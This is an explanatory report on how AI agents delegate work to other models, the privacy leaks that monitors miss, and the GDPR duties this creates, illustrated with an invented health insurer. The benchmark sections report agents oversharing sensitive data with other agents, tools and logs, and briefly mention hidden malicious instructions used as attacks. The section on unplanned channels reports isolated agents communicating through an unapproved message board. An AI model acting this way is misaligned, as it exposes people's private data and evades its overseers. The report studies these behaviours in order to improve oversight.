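# Controlling which models an AI agent delegates work to

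## What happens when an agent hands work to another model?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe these steps as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Many agents can also pass part of the task to another model. A coding agent may have a smaller model search a large codebase, and one company's office assistant may use another company's model to draft a letter. The data for that part of the task is sent too, possibly to a different country or to a company that has no contract with the data's owner.

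In this report, the overseer is whoever is accountable for the data, such as a security team, a data protection officer or an administrator. For any such transfer, the overseer needs to know whether they can see it and whether they can decide where the data goes.

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and gives parts of it to others. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts, with its own instructions, to do one part of a task. The context is all the text a model receives for a step, including instructions, documents, earlier messages and tool results. A hand-off is the message, including its context, that an agent sends to pass work to another model or agent. Inference means running a model on an input to produce an output. Encryption can protect a document on disk and on the network, but the machine running inference ordinarily needs the text in readable form, wherever that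 machine is.

An invented German health insurer will serve as the running example. A policyholder sends in a surgeon's report and an invoice for a knee operation, and asks for a follow-up scan. The insurer's claims agent has an orchestrator that runs in an EU data centre, and it hands out three pieces of work:

- (a) A smaller model from the same provider pulls the billing codes out of the invoice.
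- (b) The assistant in the insurer's office software, which can use another company's model, drafts the decision letter.
- (c) A clinic's own scheduling agent, at the other end of the internet, finds a date for the scan.

All three involve health data.

### One hand-off, step by step

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces a hand-off to four choices: the instruction, the context, the tools and the model. For an overseer, the context determines what information is sent, the model determines where it goes, and the tools determine what else the subagent can fetch while it runs.

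The orchestrator's context contains a list of available subagents, with a short description of each. In the Java toolkit described in *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 4)* (Tzolov, 2026), the model compares the job with these descriptions. If one fits, the model produces a tool call that names the subagent and describes the task. Ordinary software around the model then carries out the call.

The task description is free text. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the orchestrating model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes a message summarising the job. For the invoice, that message might be one line asking for billing codes, or it might also include the diagnosis as background.

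The amount of context an agent passes along with a task varies a great deal. An ordinary Claude Code subagent receives its own instructions, the message and usually the project's standing instruction files, but not the earlier conversation. A "fork" receives the entire conversation so far, and under the default settings Claude can start one without asking. Forks are also cheaper than ordinary subagents for tasks that need the same background, because the provider can reuse processing it has already done on the shared text. This creates a financial incentive to copy everything. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies about their practice, found that in some customer-facing systems, too, a router agent gives a specialist agent the original context "in its entirety".

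In *How agents can delegate better*, Tomasev and Yadav (2026) give the opposite advice to Google's. They say an orchestrator that handles payroll should never pass all its information to a subagent, both for security and because surplus text makes the subagent perform worse. Ruan and colleagues warn against both "noisy over-sharing" and leaving out something critical. In their design, a language model decides how much to share for each subtask.

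Claude Code then chooses the subagent's model. It uses the model the orchestrator named in the call, if there is one, then the one in the subagent's definition file, then the one in an environment setting. If none of these specifies a model, the subagent uses the same model as the parent conversation.

The software then packs the instructions, message and context into a request and sends it to the servers that run the chosen model. The subagent runs its own loop, and its later requests include what it has gathered, so the second model can receive more than the hand-off message contained. For example, a subagent with permission to read files may open the surgeon's report while looking for a billing code, which sends the report to the smaller model as well. In Claude Code, a subagent may also start further subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation, while Tzolov's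 toolkit does not allow subagents to start others.

The subagent sends back a short summary, and its searches and intermediate results stay out of the main conversation, which is what engineers want. But Claude Code keeps the subagent's transcript in a separate file, so an overseer who reads only the main conversation sees a list of billing codes and may find no trace of the surgeon's report.

### Why delegate at all?

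Agents usually delegate work for reasons of context, cost, specialisation or speed. A long task fills the context with logs and search results, and models tend to make worse decisions as it fills. A subagent keeps that material in its own context and returns a paragraph. Tomasev and Yadav report that Google Cloud customers keep asking whether a smaller, cheaper model could handle a given task. A subagent with narrow instructions and few tools may do its job better than a generalist. Several subagents can also work at the same time.

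The measured benefits of delegation are less consistent than that list suggests. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 166 work tasks, from course administration to stock-market analysis, and compared agents that could delegate with agents that had to work alone. They had judged beforehand that 77 of the tasks needed no subagent. Delegation generally raised costs, but most of the six open-source models also succeeded more often and worked more efficiently. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, cost more and did worse. Only Kimi K3 improved on success, efficiency and cost together.

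Careful delegation can improve an agent's results and lower its cost. When Ruan and colleagues tuned their orchestrator's instructions with cost in mind, its score on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, rose by about three points and the average cost fell by 18.5%. In *Building an internal agent*, by contrast, an engineer added subagents to a company's in-house agent and did not find them particularly important, though they later proved useful for handing a model one narrow decision inside an otherwise ordinary program.

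This is fairly good news for control. If many hand-offs are optional, an overseer who forbids one will often still get the task done but lose some money or convenience.

Deliberately built systems of connected agents were rare in mid-2026 among the marketplaces, insurers and financial firms that Reid and colleagues consulted, except for coding agents. The researchers spoke only with selected companies, so their findings cannot be used to estimate how common such systems are. But they also found that suppliers are building agents into everyday office software, which brings delegation to organisations that never set out to build such systems.

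### The kinds of hand-off, and who chooses the model

In the simplest hand-off, an agent gives work to a subagent that runs on the same model or a smaller one from the same provider, as in the insurer's invoice job. The agent often chooses the model itself. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project to put a body of theory into machine-checkable form, the orchestrator sets each subagent's role, instructions, files and model tier, and the subagent has no access to the orchestrator's conversation.

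Product defaults also determine which model does the work. When a Claude Code user runs the main conversation on Claude Fable, the built-in subagent for searching code runs on Claude Opus if the user connects through a Claude subscription, but stays on Fable if they connect through Amazon Bedrock. Few users will know which applies to them. An organisation can instead leave the choice to a router, software that assigns each request to a model, typically by weighing difficulty against price. Tomasev and Yadav call this a popular choice among customers. In all these cases the insurer keeps the same provider and probably the same contract, but somebody still has to check that the smaller model runs in the EU.

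In the letter-drafting job, a product the insurer already pays for includes a second company's model. Microsoft's Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and its other office programs, can use Anthropic's Claude models. When it does, Anthropic acts as a subprocessor, meaning that it handles personal data for Microsoft, which is itself handling the data for its customer. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, an administrator switches Anthropic's models on or off for the organisation, a person who builds an agent in Copilot Studio selects its model, and an employee working in Excel can click "Try Claude". Copilot displays an on-screen indicator when Claude is in use.

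If none of them acts, the default setting applies, and defaults can change. Lamanna wrote for Microsoft on 5 November that the setting was off by default in the EU (*Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, 2026). Nine days later, Topedia Blog reported that Microsoft would enable the models by default on 9 December unless an administrator had disabled them (*Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary*, 2026). An administrator at the insurer who saw the switch off in November and left it alone could therefore find it on after 9 December. Microsoft also documents a separate setting for Claude in its office programs, which was already on by default for European customers whose accounts were created after 25 March 2026.

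An agent can also reach another model by itself, through a tool or a command. Claude Code's subagents can have access to a command line and to servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use outside tools and data. A command can send text to any model service that the machine's network and credentials allow, and a document translation tool may itself run a language model. The agent decides to use another model when it runs such a command, but the tool's builder made that decision in advance, and the agent and its user may not know that a second model is involved. The insurer has not planned any hand-off like this, but if its claims agent can run scripts to read scanned invoices, it may already be able to make one.

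The clinic's scheduling agent belongs to another organisation. Agents from different organisations can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google published in April 2025 and that reached version 1.0 in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains what the two sides exchange. The remote agent publishes a card that lists its abilities, its address and how to log in. The caller sends a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data. The remote agent can answer directly or open a task, which the caller can track until the result comes back.

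A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the caller doesn't learn its tools, memory, plan or model. The insurer chooses the clinic, but the clinic or its software supplier chooses the model. That model might run at the clinic or on another continent, and the clinic's agent might delegate further. The protocol doesn't reveal any of this, so the insurer would have to ask or settle it by contract.

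### Seeing a hand-off and steering it

Two kinds of software help an overseer monitor delegation. Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data leaving an organisation and warns about it, blocks it or records it. A gateway is a server through which an organisation sends all its calls to models, so that they can be checked, logged and routed. Routing means deciding which model, provider and region receive a call, so a gateway can also control delegation.

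Data residency is a rule or promise that data stays in a named country or region. Some promises cover only storage and others also cover processing, a difference that matters a great deal with language models. Lamanna announced that by the end of 2026, Claude's processing for European Copilot customers is due to take place inside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, "where their data is already stored". Before that change, the insurer's letter could be stored in Europe and still leave the boundary whenever Claude worked on it.

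Customers who buy a hosted service are still responsible for data handling, including when Microsoft is the host. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* describes an orchestrator with specialist agents in several world regions, and advises customers to treat each region as a separate deployment with its own identity, network and configuration.

The insurer has a different kind of control over each of its three hand-offs. It makes the invoice call itself, so it can route the call through a gateway and set which model is used. Microsoft's service makes the call to Claude for the letter, and that call doesn't pass through the insurer's gateway, so the insurer can switch the model off but can't monitor the call. The insurer can read the message to the clinic before it goes out and can decline to send it. Once the message is sent, the clinic controls the data and chooses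 the model.

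## What do existing monitors miss when agents pass work on?

Most privacy filters for language models check the final answer just before it reaches the user. That made sense for chatbots, where the answer was the only thing that left the model. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) gives five reasons why it no longer works for agents. An agent draws on many data sources, and each leaks in its own way. It works in steps, so sensitive text appears in queries, tool calls and notes well before the final answer. It keeps a memory, and something it stored for one user can surface for another. It often has wider permissions than its current task needs. Finally, every redaction makes the agent somewhat less useful, so setting one filter to maximum doesn't solve the problem.

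Hand-offs are among those intermediate steps. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare system whose scheduling agent produced a clean appointment confirmation but had sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent, which handled verification.

The German insurer could easily end up in the same position. The claims agent may send the clinic the surgeon's whole report. The policyholder then gets a message saying that the scan is on Tuesday at ten, and a filter on that message would find nothing to remove.

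### Each company holds one piece

The other companies involved also run monitors, but each covers only its own part of the job. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) observes that a company in an AI supply chain can usually see and control only the components it manages itself. In the insurer's case, the orchestrator's provider handles the invoice, Microsoft and Anthropic handle the letter, and the clinic's supplier handles the request for a date. None of them knows what the others received. The clinic's supplier also cannot know which details the clinic needed, so a diagnosis in the request looks like ordinary medical traffic.

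Longer chains make this worse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers an agent A that delegates to B, which passes part of the work to C and then reports to A on C's performance. The paper's example report lists a completed subtask, a quality score of 0.87 and five GPU-hours of computing, but nothing about the data C received. A has to trust B's checking, which the paper suggests a third party could certify. If the clinic's agent passed the request on to a calendar service, the insurer might get back a date and a status line.

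An organisation that runs every agent itself still has a milder version of this problem. Reid and colleagues list "distributed multi-agent state" as a risk factor, because the context and reasoning behind a decision are spread over several agents and no single record contains them all. Claude Code, for example, keeps subagents' transcripts in separate files.

The evidence is mixed on whether harmless fragments held by different agents can add up to something sensitive. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) checked 172,949 pairs of agents for facts that their combined views revealed but neither agent held alone. A judge model flagged 503 pairs, and a manual audit rejected all of them. Earlier work cited in the paper did reconstruct private attributes by combining harmless answers from several agents, but in that work an adversary was deliberately collecting the answers.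 In ordinary operation, the bigger problem seems to be that agents disclose sensitive information outright in places the overseer doesn't monitor.

### AgentLeak's measurements

AgentLeak, a benchmark from February 2026, measures how often this happens. It has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Every scenario gives the agents a task and a "vault" of sensitive fields, such as diagnoses, account numbers or salaries. Two specialists rated how necessary each field was for the task, and a field went on the allowed list only if both thought the task probably or definitely required it. The median vault has 29 fields, of which the task needs three.

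The researchers ran the scenarios on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that handed work to a second agent. They excluded 21 runs that timed out or were incomplete, which left 4,979 paired runs. A run counts as a leak if at least one field outside the allowed list appears.

With two agents, the final output leaked in 27.2% of runs, the messages between agents in 68.8%, and the shared memory in 46.7%. At least one of the three leaked in 68.9% of runs. A single agent can leak only through its final output, which happened in 43.2% of runs.

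Adding a second agent reduced the private information in the final outputs, so an auditor who compared only outputs would conclude that delegation had improved privacy. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that part of the reduction may come from the more structured instructions the coordinator received.

An audit that checks only final outputs would miss roughly 60% of the runs that leaked. About 3,430 of the 4,979 runs leaked somewhere, and in 2,076 of those the leak appeared in a message or the shared memory but not in the final output. The abstract's claim that output-only audits miss 41.7% of violations slightly misdescribes this result, because 41.7% is the share of all runs, including those in which nothing leaked.

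Based on the same numbers, an overseer should probably focus on the messages. A monitor that caught every leak in the messages would have flagged almost every leaking run (68.8% against 68.9%), and the shared memory never leaked in a run where both the messages and the output were clean.

The five models differed a great deal:

| Model | Final output leaked | Messages between agents leaked | Output clean, leak elsewhere |
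|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |

GPT-4o looks much safer than GPT-4o mini when judged by its final outputs, but its messages to another agent are no safer. Results also varied by field, with 62.4% of healthcare runs combining a clean output with a leak elsewhere, compared with 24.6% of corporate runs.

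Output filters do what they promise and no more. In a smaller sample without attacks, one such filter cut leakage in final outputs from 48% to 1%, while internal leakage stayed at 31%. An instruction to respect privacy brought the output figure down to 19% and the internal one only to 29%. (Redacting the internal messages themselves did work in a prototype, at some cost in completed tasks.)

El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested tool calls and system logs, using 100 scenarios per model. Agents sent unneeded sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of these scenarios, depending on the model, and leaks into the logs were generally even more common. Both matter to the insurer because a tool may belong to another company, and the log an investigator would rely on may contain an extra copy of the medical record.

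### How far to trust these figures

All five models date from 2024, and companies choosing a model in late 2026 have much better ones available.

Half of the scenarios also include an attack, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a document, but the attacks don't appear to explain the high leakage. In the paper's breakdown, messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% with a weak attack and 66.3% with a strong one.

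The attack-free figure is also hard to reconcile with a separate attack-free test of four popular agent-building frameworks, where messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of cases. The paper attributes the gap to the attacks in the main experiment, but that can't be right if the attack-free runs there leaked 69.3% of the time. In the sample used to test filters, final outputs leaked more often than internal channels, the reverse of the main result. Without a better explanation, it seems safest to say that these older models overshared with other agents in roughly a third to two thirds of ordinary runs, and even the lower rate would be a serious problem for a health insurer.

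The paper also defines a leak strictly. One stray phone number counts as much as a complete medical file, and any field the task doesn't need counts even if no outsider reads it. The paper is not entirely consistent here either, because its formal rule exempts the fields that the task needs, but a table of definitions treats everything in the vault as off limits between agents.

In explaining the strict count, El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between breaking a rule against unnecessary sharing, raising the risk of a later breach, and an actual breach, in which an unauthorised party gets the data. Their benchmark mainly measures rule-breaking, and they don't claim that every case of oversharing between agents is a breach.

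Whether the strict count is the right one depends mostly on who receives the message. Suppose the surgeon's report mentions that the policyholder was once treated for depression, and the orchestrator includes this in the invoice job, although neither the billing codes nor the scan date requires it. The smaller model doing that job belongs to the same provider. If it also runs under the same contract in the same EU data centre, no new party has learned anything. Calling this a leak in the everyday sense overstates the harm, though there is now another copy, perhaps in a transcript that someone will later read or steal, and making that copy may still breach data protection law.

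If the orchestrator sends the same line to the clinic's scheduling agent, another organisation holds it, and the insurer can't take it back. The same goes for a subagent that runs in a country where the insurer has promised not to send data. In these cases the strict definition is correct, because the disclosure happens when the message arrives, whether or not anyone reads it.

AgentLeak doesn't record this difference, so Ogundoyin and Ikram used 485 of its scenarios to count which agents received the data. They ran the scenarios with a newer open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, and arranged two to ten agents in different layouts. The share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. But the share in which protected data reached an agent added beyond the original two rose from zero with two agents, where none had been added, to as much as 52.2% with seven agents in a hierarchy. An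 overseer who counted only the runs with leaks would miss this growth in the number of recipients.

Their results also show that a monitor needs to cover the replies and follow-up questions as well as the original hand-off. In runs of up to 20 turns, they recorded 339 first disclosures of the protected fact. Only 19 came in the first turn, and most appeared by the third. Agents disclosed the fact in 25.9% of turns where they had to confirm a detail, compared with 2.4% of turns that handed over work. The researchers scripted the types of turn, so real conversations will have a different mix.

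### Do newer models do better?

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) tested agents that negotiate for different parties, which is closer to the insurer's dealings with the clinic. Its 200 tasks involve three to seven agents, each holding private information that it can't ignore because the information bears directly on the negotiation. GPT-5 revealed or hinted at 35.1% of the private items when it wasn't told which ones were sensitive, and 25.0% when its instructions listed them and set penalties for disclosure. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 56.0% and 50.7%. Most of these disclosures were hints. Under explicit instructions, the five models fully revealed between 5.0% and 10.5% of the items. The negotiations were very hard, and the agents rarely reached agreement, so routine work such as booking a scan should put less pressure on agents to reveal private information.

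*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent benchmark that covers models close to the current frontier. It contains 265 workplace scenarios, such as a hospital discharge, in which a team of people shares a system of agents. Each fact is labelled with whether the task needs it and which team members are allowed to know it. A message can therefore go wrong by including an irrelevant fact or by giving a useful one to someone who isn't allowed to know it.

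All the agents in the main comparison had a strong instruction to protect privacy. When each user had an agent and the agents messaged one another directly, Claude Fable 5.1 passed on 11.4% of the facts that the task didn't call for and exposed 10.2% of restricted facts to someone who shouldn't have them. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 11.9% and 13.1%. The older Kimi K2.5 had much higher rates, 47.5% and 33.6%, while its successor, Kimi K3, had rates of 19.7% and 15.2%.

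That is real progress, but the 69% and 11% figures aren't directly comparable. AgentLeak reports the share of runs with at least one leak, while PiSAs, the newer benchmark, reports the share of individual facts that leaked in any of three attempts. Even with a low rate per fact, many runs can still contain a leak. PiSAs also reports a failure rate per run, between 79.6% and 100% across all models and layouts, but this isn't a leak rate because it includes runs in which the agents merely failed to collect a fact they needed.

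Gupta and colleagues broke down the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single agent, by the kind of fact leaked. It passed on only 0.2% of personal details that had nothing to do with the task, compared with 35.7% of private details attached to a fact the task needed and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should have played no part in the decision. A comparable claims agent probably wouldn't tell the clinic about the policyholder's divorce, but it might well explain why the scan is urgent. This kind of leak is hard for a monitor to spot because the explanation reads like a normal part of the job.

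Shared memory also looks worse in Gupta and colleagues' study than it did in AgentLeak. When agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had both private and shared memory, the rate of inappropriate facts in messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4% under the strong privacy instruction. But the agents were reading facts from the memory instead of asking one another. An overseer who monitored only the messages would have recorded an improvement, even though exposure to the wrong users rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0% across the instruction levels.

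*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) is at the low end of the published figures, with average leakage of roughly 1% to 5% across 4,410 conversation set-ups between paired agents. The seven models tested were small open-weight ones, so model quality doesn't explain the low rate. A judge model decided which facts were inappropriate to share in each situation, and the rate is the share of those facts that leaked, counting only facts the agent stated in full. Each invented person had 147 personal attributes on average, so a few per cent can still mean several private facts in one conversation. Leakage rose as much as threefold when the conversation went from one turn to six. The model that leaked least, Llama 3.1 8B, shared only about a quarter of what the task required.

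### Do models tell other agents more than they tell people?

Companies mostly test a model's discretion by talking to it as a person would. If a model is less careful when talking to other software, those tests will make its hand-offs look safer than they are. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tested for this in *The Interlocutor Effect* by giving four of the 2024 models the same sensitive records and data policy in 222 scenarios. They varied only whether the recipient was described as a human user or an automated agent, and whether the reply was in plain text or JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data. They collected 3,464 responses.

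In plain text, the models leaked private data in 83.3% of responses to a human and 94.8% of responses to an agent. In JSON, the rates were nearly equal, at 82.6% and 83.1%. The rates are high because the researchers designed the requests to draw out private data. With ordinary requests, the leakage rate was 12%.

The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 23 percentage points, comes from Llama 3.3 70B, but a more controlled follow-up found no significant effect on that model. The evidence is better for GPT-4o. In 100 scenarios with deliberately vague requests, it disclosed an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary human user, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an agent. Both increases over the ordinary user were statistically significant, but the difference between the engineer and the agent was not. GPT-4o may therefore become less careful when the setting sounds technical,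 whether the recipient is a human or an agent.

The effect is probably real for some models, but it is modest, and nobody has yet shown that it is specific to agents. It was largest in healthcare, where leakage rose from 59.0% to 83.0% in plain text and the gap was still ten points in JSON. The insurer should test its claims agent on the messages it writes to other agents, in the format it will use, and not assume that good behaviour in a chat window carries over.

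### Channels that nobody set up

In all of these benchmarks, the researchers built the channels between the agents and recorded what passed through them. An overseer in a real organisation may not have a complete list of channels to record, since agents can also pass work through channels no one set up. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a message board nobody had approved.

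## What do data rules require when another model receives the data?

The insurer is responsible for the policyholder's data in every hand-off, including those its monitors miss. The main European rules are in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which assigns organisations duties by role. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, sometimes using subprocessors. The insurer is the controller for its claims data, and the company that supplies its orchestrator's model is a processor.

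Data rules assign legal roles to the company running a model, not to the model itself. Switching models therefore changes little in law if the same company runs both in the same place and for the same purpose, but it changes a great deal if a new company receives the data.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), suggests analysing such cases by imagining that a person or an outside firm did the agent's work. An agent that books an employee's business trip uses much the same data as an office assistant or a travel agency would, so a company can start from the legal analysis it would do for them. The company then adds whatever is specific to the agent, such as its memory, its logs and any extra services it calls.

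Spanish guidance doesn't bind the insurer's German regulator. But *Spain Issues Comprehensive Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) describes the guidance as the most detailed treatment by a regulator so far, following a shorter analysis by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office.

### The insurer's three hand-offs

The invoice goes to a smaller model from a provider that is already the insurer's processor. If the provider runs that model itself, no new company receives the data and the existing contract probably covers the job. If the provider runs the model on another company's servers, that company is a subprocessor, and the insurer has to check whether it has authorised that company.

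Sharing too much personal data between two agents can break the law even when both run on the same provider's machines, because the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose (Article 5). This principle is known as data minimisation, and Article 25 requires controllers to build such principles into their systems from the start and make them the default. The AEPD applies minimisation to each step of a job as well as to the whole job. In its example, an agent checking the grammar of an email doesn't need the recipient's name, while the step that sends the email needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the text. By the same reasoning, a model that extracts billing codes needs the lines of the invoice, but not the policyholder's name or the surgeon's report.

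The decision letter involves a second company, because when Copilot uses Claude, Microsoft is the insurer's processor and Anthropic is Microsoft's subprocessor. Article 28 of the GDPR bars a processor from engaging another without the controller's prior written authorisation. That authorisation can be specific, naming the company and the job, or general. Under a general authorisation, the processor can add or replace subprocessors, but it must tell the controller about each planned change so that the controller can object.

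The difference between specific and general authorisation matters most when the controller does not reply. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, explains in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) that a processor that requests specific authorisation and hears nothing by the deadline must treat the request as refused. Under a general authorisation, the processor can normally go ahead with the new subprocessor if the controller does not object. At a large insurer, the legal department may receive the notice while IT controls the setting that enables Claude. Unless the two departments talk to each other, the company can legally authorise a subprocessor that its administrators meant to keep out.

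The clinic is probably a separate controller, because it treats patients for its own purposes. The AEPD describes the two parties as separate controllers in the reverse case, where a health centre's agent sends treatment data to an insurer. If so, Article 28 doesn't govern the relationship between the clinic and the insurer. The insurer has no right to veto the company whose model runs the clinic's scheduling agent, and the clinic is responsible for vetting that company. Reid and colleagues describe the same limit in governance, where no organisation has "unilateral reach" over the whole system once several deploy agents under shared rules.

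The insurer is still responsible for its decision to disclose the data. It needs a legal basis for sending the data, must tell the policyholder who receives it, and should send only what the booking requires, such as a name, the type of scan and some possible dates. The roles depend on the facts. If the clinic's agent only searched for appointments elsewhere on the insurer's instructions, the clinic could be a processor for that job.

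All three jobs involve health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Delegation doesn't automatically require a new exception. According to the AEPD, an agent that does nothing beyond the original processing can rely on the original legal basis. If a provider also keeps the invoice to train its models, that goes beyond the original processing and needs a separate legal basis and exception.

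### Knowing every company in the chain

In July 2024, Denmark's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a controller must identify every company in a chain of processors, or only the first line of subprocessors. The question arose from public bodies' problems with cloud services, where one supplier often relies on many others.

The EDPB says the controller should have the identity of every processor and subprocessor "readily available at all times", however low the risk. This means each company's name, address and contact person, and a description of what it does with the data. Processors have to supply this information without being asked and keep it up to date. Before deciding whether to authorise a subprocessor, the controller should also receive that company's location and proof of its safeguards.

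The rules are this strict for practical reasons. People have a right to ask who has received their data, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they are generally entitled to the recipients' identities, not just categories such as "IT suppliers". A controller also needs to react quickly to a breach several companies down the chain, and to have someone to contact if a company in the middle becomes insolvent.

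Agents complicate this because a list of subprocessors shows only who may receive data. Suppose the insurer has approved four model providers and its orchestrator picks one for each claim. If the policyholder asks who received the surgeon's report, the list narrows the answer to four providers, so the insurer also needs a record of the hand-offs made for that claim, including any that a subagent made on its own. The AEPD similarly wants controllers to design and document the data flows, identifying the third parties behind each system and their legal roles.

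Besides knowing who the companies are, the controller must verify that each one offers sufficient guarantees. The EDPB says this duty applies at any level of risk, but the depth of the checks can vary with the risk, and health data would call for deeper ones. A controller can rely on what its processor tells it, but must ask for more if the information looks incomplete or wrong. It doesn't have to collect every contract between a processor and a subprocessor, although the EDPB suggests checking a sample. Even a good contract is not enough, because it doesn't prove that anyone has put the promised safeguards in place.

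If Anthropic failed to meet its obligations, Microsoft would be fully liable to the insurer, but the insurer would still be accountable to the policyholder and the regulator. According to the EDPB, a controller remains responsible even if it has practical difficulty controlling which subprocessors its supplier engages.

*EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes these expectations as relatively high. *EDPB opinion on controller accountability in sub processing chains*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the EDPB issued the opinion without the public consultation that usually precedes its guidelines, because the procedure didn't require one. The opinion is not legislation, and a court could read the GDPR differently. But it is addressed to the regulators who would investigate the insurer, so the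 insurer would be unwise to plan on a looser reading.

### Can an agent choose a subprocessor at run time?

An agent can choose a provider in a fraction of a second, but Article 28 requires prior authorisation. Whether the agent's choice can meet that requirement depends on which providers it can choose from.

There is a good argument that an agent may choose freely among companies the insurer has already approved, because the rule applies to adding a company to the chain and does not require fresh approval for each request sent to it. With four approved providers, the orchestrator could send one invoice to the first and the next to another. The AEPD similarly recommends a catalogue of services, including language models and their versions, that can serve as an allowlist for particular kinds of work.

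Some would go further and let the agent pick any provider that meets set conditions. The EDPB says a general authorisation should come with criteria to guide the processor's choice, such as technical safeguards, expertise and reliability. Software could check a few of these, for example whether a provider hosts in the EU, holds a security certificate and promises not to train on customers' data. The AEPD sees agents as a promising way to check that suppliers keep to their terms.

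According to the EDPB, though, criteria guide which subprocessors a processor may propose, and the controller makes the final decision on each one. Even under a general authorisation, the processor must tell the controller about a new company early enough for the controller to object. A notice sent milliseconds before the data leaves is too late. The new company must also accept, by contract, data protection obligations that are the same in substance as the original processor's. An agent that opened an account with an unfamiliar provider would probably accept that provider's standard terms instead. The AEPD warns about agents entering into contracts and giving consent on someone's behalf.

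If the insurer operates the agent and the agent calls a new provider directly, the agent is acting for the insurer, which is the controller. The provider is then the insurer's own processor, so the rule on authorising subprocessors doesn't apply. But the insurer may only use processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it needs a contract with each of them. It doesn't meet these requirements if the agent picks a company that nobody has vetted.

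Under the safest reading, an agent may choose among approved companies but may not add one. The EDPB's opinion doesn't address software that selects suppliers, and a regulator might one day accept a well-designed automatic check followed by prompt notice. Relying on that possibility would be risky for an insurer that handles medical records.

Approving a very long list of subprocessors is also difficult. If a marketplace sends each request to the cheapest available of sixty companies hosting the same open-weight model, it could supply all sixty names and addresses, but the insurer would have to verify each company's guarantees. The EDPB also wants a clear division of responsibilities where a controller authorises several subprocessors, and choosing whichever company is cheapest at the time hardly provides one.

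Unplanned hand-offs are worse. If the claims agent runs a script that sends a scanned invoice to an unlisted translation service, the insurer has no contract with the service and may not know it exists. The insurer might also have to report the incident to its regulator, because the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes a breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure.

### Residency and legal control

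The GDPR allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) but restricts such transfers. Within the EU, Article 1 forbids restricting the movement of personal data on data protection grounds, so the GDPR lets the insurer use a data centre in Dublin as freely as one in Frankfurt.

Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, reproduces the relevant articles in *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*. A transfer is straightforward if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately (Article 45). Without such a decision, the sender needs safeguards, most often standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved (Article 46). Article 49 adds exceptions for specific situations, such as explicit consent from someone who has been told of the risks. The last-resort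 exception, for a controller's compelling interests, covers only transfers that are not repetitive and concern a limited number of people. An agent that sends claims abroad every day could not rely on it.

The insurer has work to do before any of these transfers starts, even if a subprocessor sends the data. The EDPB expects a map of the transfers showing which data goes where and why. If the transfer relies on an adequacy decision, the insurer checks that the decision covers it and is still in force. The Court of Justice has already struck down two such decisions for the United States. If the transfer relies on contract clauses, someone must assess whether the destination's laws would prevent the recipient from honouring them. The exporting processor can prepare that assessment, but the insurer should review it and be able to show it to a regulator. The insurer can also instruct its processors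 not to transfer data, or to transfer it only to certain countries, and they must pass that instruction down the chain of subprocessors.

A promise to store data in Europe doesn't rule out transfers, since a model may process the data elsewhere and staff abroad may be able to read it. The EDPB treats remote access from outside the EEA as a transfer if it meets the usual criteria, and wants it included in the map of transfers. If a support contractor in the United States opens a log containing the insurer's letter, that may therefore count as a transfer, even though the file stays on its German server.

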